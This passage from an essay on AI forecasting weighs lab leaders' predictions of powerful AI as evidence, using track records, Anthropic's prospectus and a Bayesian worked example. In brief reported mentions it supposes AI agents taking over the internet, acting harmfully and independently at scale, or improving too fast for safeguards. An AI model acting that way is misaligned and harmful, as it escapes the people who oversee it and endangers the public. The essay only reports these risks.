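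The remaining tasks are harder to judge. The best models learn unfamiliar text games about as well as the best people, but agents have had trouble with real-time games. Greenblatt's large programs worked but had bugs. Nothing yet suggests that a model can write a prize-winning book or screenplay by itself. Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win, so if AI fails at both the book and the screenplay, it must do everything else. Marcus is still ahead with 13 months left, even though AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

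Greenblatt was right that the 90% forecast would fail, but his own predictions for 2026 were too cautious. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row of the table. The trend he followed pointed to a METR horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached both by May. He also expected AI companies' revenue to reach a rate of around $100 billion a year by May 2027. Anthropic alone was at $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

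In April he acknowledged that he had been wrong and made a bolder prediction. He said that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, about half the time, large software tasks that would take people years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. No public test measures performance on such long tasks well enough to show whether this prediction is right.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

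The AI Futures Project has also checked the scenario it published in April 2025. It first compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario put 13 months away would take 20 months. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

Some of the scenario's predictions were close. It predicted that the leading company would have annual revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Its description of early 2026, which centred on automating coding, was also mostly accurate. But it predicted that models would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which apparently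 hasn't happened.

The overall pace depends on how the group averages these results. For 2025, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a higher figure, 75 to 84%, because nearly half of them were about computing power. The scenario predicted faster progress than its authors' own median forecasts, so progress slower than the scenario does not by itself show that those forecasts were wrong.

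At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding at the leading lab in mid-2027. But the scenario's most dramatic events all happen in 2027, after AI starts to speed up its own development. Real progress that matches the scenario's gradual early stages is weak evidence of whether that acceleration will happen as described.

### What forecasters get right

Forecasters do well when they predict a measured quantity about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly from an audience that takes rapid AI progress seriously. Half of the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

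| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
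| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

People who expected powerful AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do every job, because they disagree about what the scores mean. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone's date for powerful AI is right.

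Predictions about how people would respond to AI were mostly too high. The forecasters overestimated public concern, Altman expected agents to change most companies sooner than they did, and Amodei's 90% prediction was much further off for the industry than for his own staff, who got the best tools first. The big exception is revenue, which even these optimists underestimated by about half.

General commentary on AI does less well. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without a probability for each prediction, because forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting only what is nearly certain.

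*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a better method. In each of five areas, including video games and mathematics, the forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of being able to do a harder one. If those probabilities are right, about five of the ten predictions should come true. If all ten came true, that would be as clear a sign of misjudgement as if none did. The heads of the labs have published no comparable predictions for powerful AI.

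## How much is a lab leader's word worth as evidence?

Since the heads of the labs have published no scored predictions for powerful AI, listeners have to decide how far to trust the speaker. A general forecast that AI will soon outdo people at almost everything is weak evidence, because a lab leader has good reasons to make it whether or not it is true. Statements about what a lab's unreleased models already do are stronger evidence, as are statements that could harm the speaker's interests.

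### What the leaders gain from bold forecasts

Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, points out that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computers and power. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Investors will also pay for the idea of self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", raised $650 million in 2026, according to The Information.

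Bold forecasts also attract staff who want to work on something historic, and they get politicians' attention. Shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman told him that the industry would deliver AGI during his term, Axios reports, citing the New York Times. In March, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI would arrive "during this Administration". Both companies chose the period their listener cared about most. It ended somewhat earlier than the end of the decade, the date Altman usually gave in public, but a year later than Amodei's Davos window, so the audience doesn't seem to have made Anthropic's forecast any bolder.

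People expect chief executives to sound confident, and missing a predicted date seems to do them little harm. The deadline for Musk's April 2024 prediction of AI smarter than the smartest human had passed by April 2026. Two months later his rocket company, SpaceX, sold shares to the public in an offering that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts at $75 billion. Investors were also buying into rockets and satellites, but his record on AI evidently didn't deter them.

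These motives explain why a leader might exaggerate, but they don't make a forecast false. Critics can have motives too. Barfield reports that more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Many academics can't afford to work on the largest models, so they have some reason to hope that other methods will succeed.

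### What insiders know first

Lab leaders see new models months before the public does, and they have internal measurements that outsiders can't make. In September 2026, for example, Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up sharply, and METR's November report on Anthropic supported his claim. Amodei's word about his own company was good evidence in this case, and people who waited for METR learned the same thing about two months later.

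This advantage lasts only until the public can use models that are as good. In January 2025 Amodei could presumably see Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the following month. Anyone can now use far better models, so his Davos forecast no longer contains any private information. A listener who wants to benefit from what he knows needs a recent statement.

Private information also covers only the start of a long forecast. If a lab's internal models were, say, six months ahead of public ones, a leader making a two-year forecast would still have to guess about the last 18 months.

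### Beliefs that came before the companies

Some leaders were predicting human-level AI before they had anything to sell. In a blog post of December 2009, Shane Legg wrote that it would most likely arrive around 2025, and that the average of his estimates was 2028. He co-founded DeepMind the next year. More than 15 years later, he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

Legg probably started DeepMind because he believed the date, and he can hardly have made it up to raise money for the company. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and the year he thought most likely has passed. The people who founded and joined the labs were also those most inclined to expect AGI soon, so their agreement partly reflects who chose to work there.

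Amodei's case is less clear. He traces his reasoning to 2019 and 2020, before he co-founded Anthropic, but he was then at OpenAI, which also needed investors. He also gave this account himself, several years later.

### Do warnings count against the speaker's interest?

In June 2026, Anthropic said that AI labs, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A company that only wanted to sell AI would have little reason to ask for limits on it, since a binding limit would restrict Anthropic's main product.

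Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI, a news site. He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He wrote this shortly before the company was due to offer shares to the public, so it is hard to read as a sales pitch.

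Kersting still thinks such warnings are a sales pitch, and sums up the companies' message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". The timing gives him some support. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June and published its report on self-improving AI three days later. According to a Miami Herald column, the company's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar". But Anthropic or its leaders issued prominent warnings in January, May, June, September and November 2026, so at least one was likely to come close to a filing date.

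A better test is what the speaker gives up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will let in outside evaluators but won't slow down unless its rivals do. Until others agree, Anthropic gives up little by asking everyone to slow down. Slowing down alone would be much stronger evidence that its leaders believe the danger is close, because the company would lose customers.

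Anthropic accepted one large cost by refusing to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company expects the dispute may also put off other customers. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue, but it is not evidence about when powerful AI will arrive.

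### Do the labs spend as if they believed it?

Anthropic's plans are consistent with its forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This plan and the company's spending commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars are together strong evidence that its leaders take recursive self-improvement seriously.

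A lab's spending on chips is weaker evidence that its leaders expect powerful AI by January 2028, because a lab that only expected demand for coding agents to grow fast would also order as many chips as it could. Most of the money is also still unspent. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October.

A lab would reveal more by doing something that makes sense only if powerful AI is near. For example, it might stop hiring people who need several years of training, or turn down profitable contracts that start in 2029. None of the labs is known to have done anything like this.

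### What Anthropic told investors

A false claim in a prospectus carries far more legal risk than one a chief executive makes at Davos. Anthropic published its prospectus, which US companies must file before they first sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The company's officers and directors sign it, and investors can sue if it contains a false statement or omits a fact that matters to the share price. US law gives listed companies some protection for their forecasts, but not for those in an initial public offering.

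The table compares public statements with prospectus passages quoted by Nolan, Carpenter (2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*) and Turner (2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*).

| Subject | Public statement | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI development | Clark, May 2026: about a 60% chance by the end of 2028 of a model that trains its own successor | Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" until it has already happened |
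| Dangerous agents | Amodei, September 2026: agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Medicine | Amodei, September 2026: cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer and other diseases |
| Code written by AI | Anthropic, June 2026: more than 80% of the code added in May | "A large and growing share" |

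The public statements include dates or figures, but the passages from the prospectus don't. This difference is hardly evidence of whether Anthropic believes its forecasts, because a careful lawyer would remove an exact date whether or not the directors believed it.

A risk listed in a prospectus is not a forecast either, since companies list risks partly because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400, so much of the length of Anthropic's section has nothing to do with superintelligence. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the list includes the possibility of models improving too fast for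 the company to put adequate safeguards in place, but "possibility" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% one.

The most useful statement for judging the lab leaders' claims is Anthropic's, quoted by Nolan, that its models are writing more and more of its code and "increasingly perform our research". This describes the present, and internal records could prove it false in court, so the company had good reason to check it. It supports the first steps of the argument that AI will take over AI research, but does not show how long the later steps will take.

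Anthropic's prospectus also counts against the idea that the warnings about AI are mainly for investors. If talk of extinction attracted investors, the company would have good reason to stress it in the document that sells its shares. The prospectus does acknowledge "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to look like a normal company. Amodei, by contrast, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%. Lawyers may have softened the prospectus's wording, which would weaken this evidence but not remove it.

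Anthropic can be vague about dates outside legal documents too. Its June report, *When AI builds itself*, includes a timeline of the company's work that puts the point where AI builds its own successors at "20XX?". Clark co-wrote that report (Fortune, 2026), a month after he published a dated forecast of the same event in his own newsletter. His personal forecast is more useful because someone can check it.

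OpenAI has no comparable public document. On 8 June 2026, it said that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus and that a listing "may be a while", according to AllMind. By late October, the listing was expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which reportedly requires $100 billion in profit before a system counts as AGI. That definition, which OpenAI accepted when money depended on it, is much stricter than the one it uses in public.

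### How far should a statement move a listener?

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let *p* be the listener's probability, before hearing the statement, that powerful AI will arrive by January 2028. Let *a* be the chance that a leader would make the statement if powerful AI is going to arrive by then, and *b* the chance that the leader would make it if it isn't. After hearing the statement, the listener's probability should be:

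*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, and that a lab leader would boldly forecast its arrival by then 90% of the time if the forecast were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 possible futures, powerful AI arrives on time in 20, and the leader makes the forecast in 18 of those. The leader also makes it in 48 of the other 80. Powerful AI therefore arrives on time in 18 of the 66 futures in which the leader makes the forecast, so hearing it should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

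A statement is stronger evidence if leaders seldom make it without good grounds, such as a specific claim that an outside evaluator is about to check. A leader might make such a claim 50% of the time if powerful AI were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't. Hearing it would then raise the probability that powerful AI is coming from 20% to 56%.

| What the listener hears | If powerful AI is coming | If it isn't | *a* / *b* | 20% becomes |
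|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bold general forecast | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| A costly or checkable claim | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| No forecast, from a leader who was free to make one | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

The second statement is less likely than the first in either case, but it should change the listener's view much more, because only the ratio of the two chances matters. The last row follows from the first. If leaders nearly always make bold forecasts when they can, a leader who stops making them gives more information than one who repeats them. This doesn't apply to the prospectus, where the lawyers would probably have removed a date anyway.

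The hard part is choosing *b*, the chance that a leader would make the claim even if it were false. A critic who thinks a leader would always promise AGI within a few years should set both *a* and *b* to 100%. The promise then has no effect on the estimate, which stays at 20% rather than falling below it.

### When several leaders agree

If three leaders made the bold forecast independently, each forecast would multiply the listener's odds by 1.5. Together they would raise the odds from 1:4 to about 0.84:1, or from a probability of 20% to 46%. But rival leaders' forecasts aren't independent, because the leaders follow the same trends in computing power and test scores and compete for the same investors and staff. Once one of them has promised powerful AI by 2028, a rival who says 2035 may seem to be running the weaker company.

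Suppose that, once the first leader has made the forecast, each of the others would repeat it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The second leader's agreement then raises the listener's probability from 27% to 28%, and the third's raises it to 29%.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from a leader who used to disagree. Hassabis kept to later dates for years while his rivals gave earlier ones, and he had less need to impress outside investors because Google owns his lab. In 2026 he moved to an earlier date, which is more informative than Amodei repeating a window he had already given. But Hassabis had seen the same public advances as everyone else that year, so a listener who has already taken those into account shouldn't count them again.
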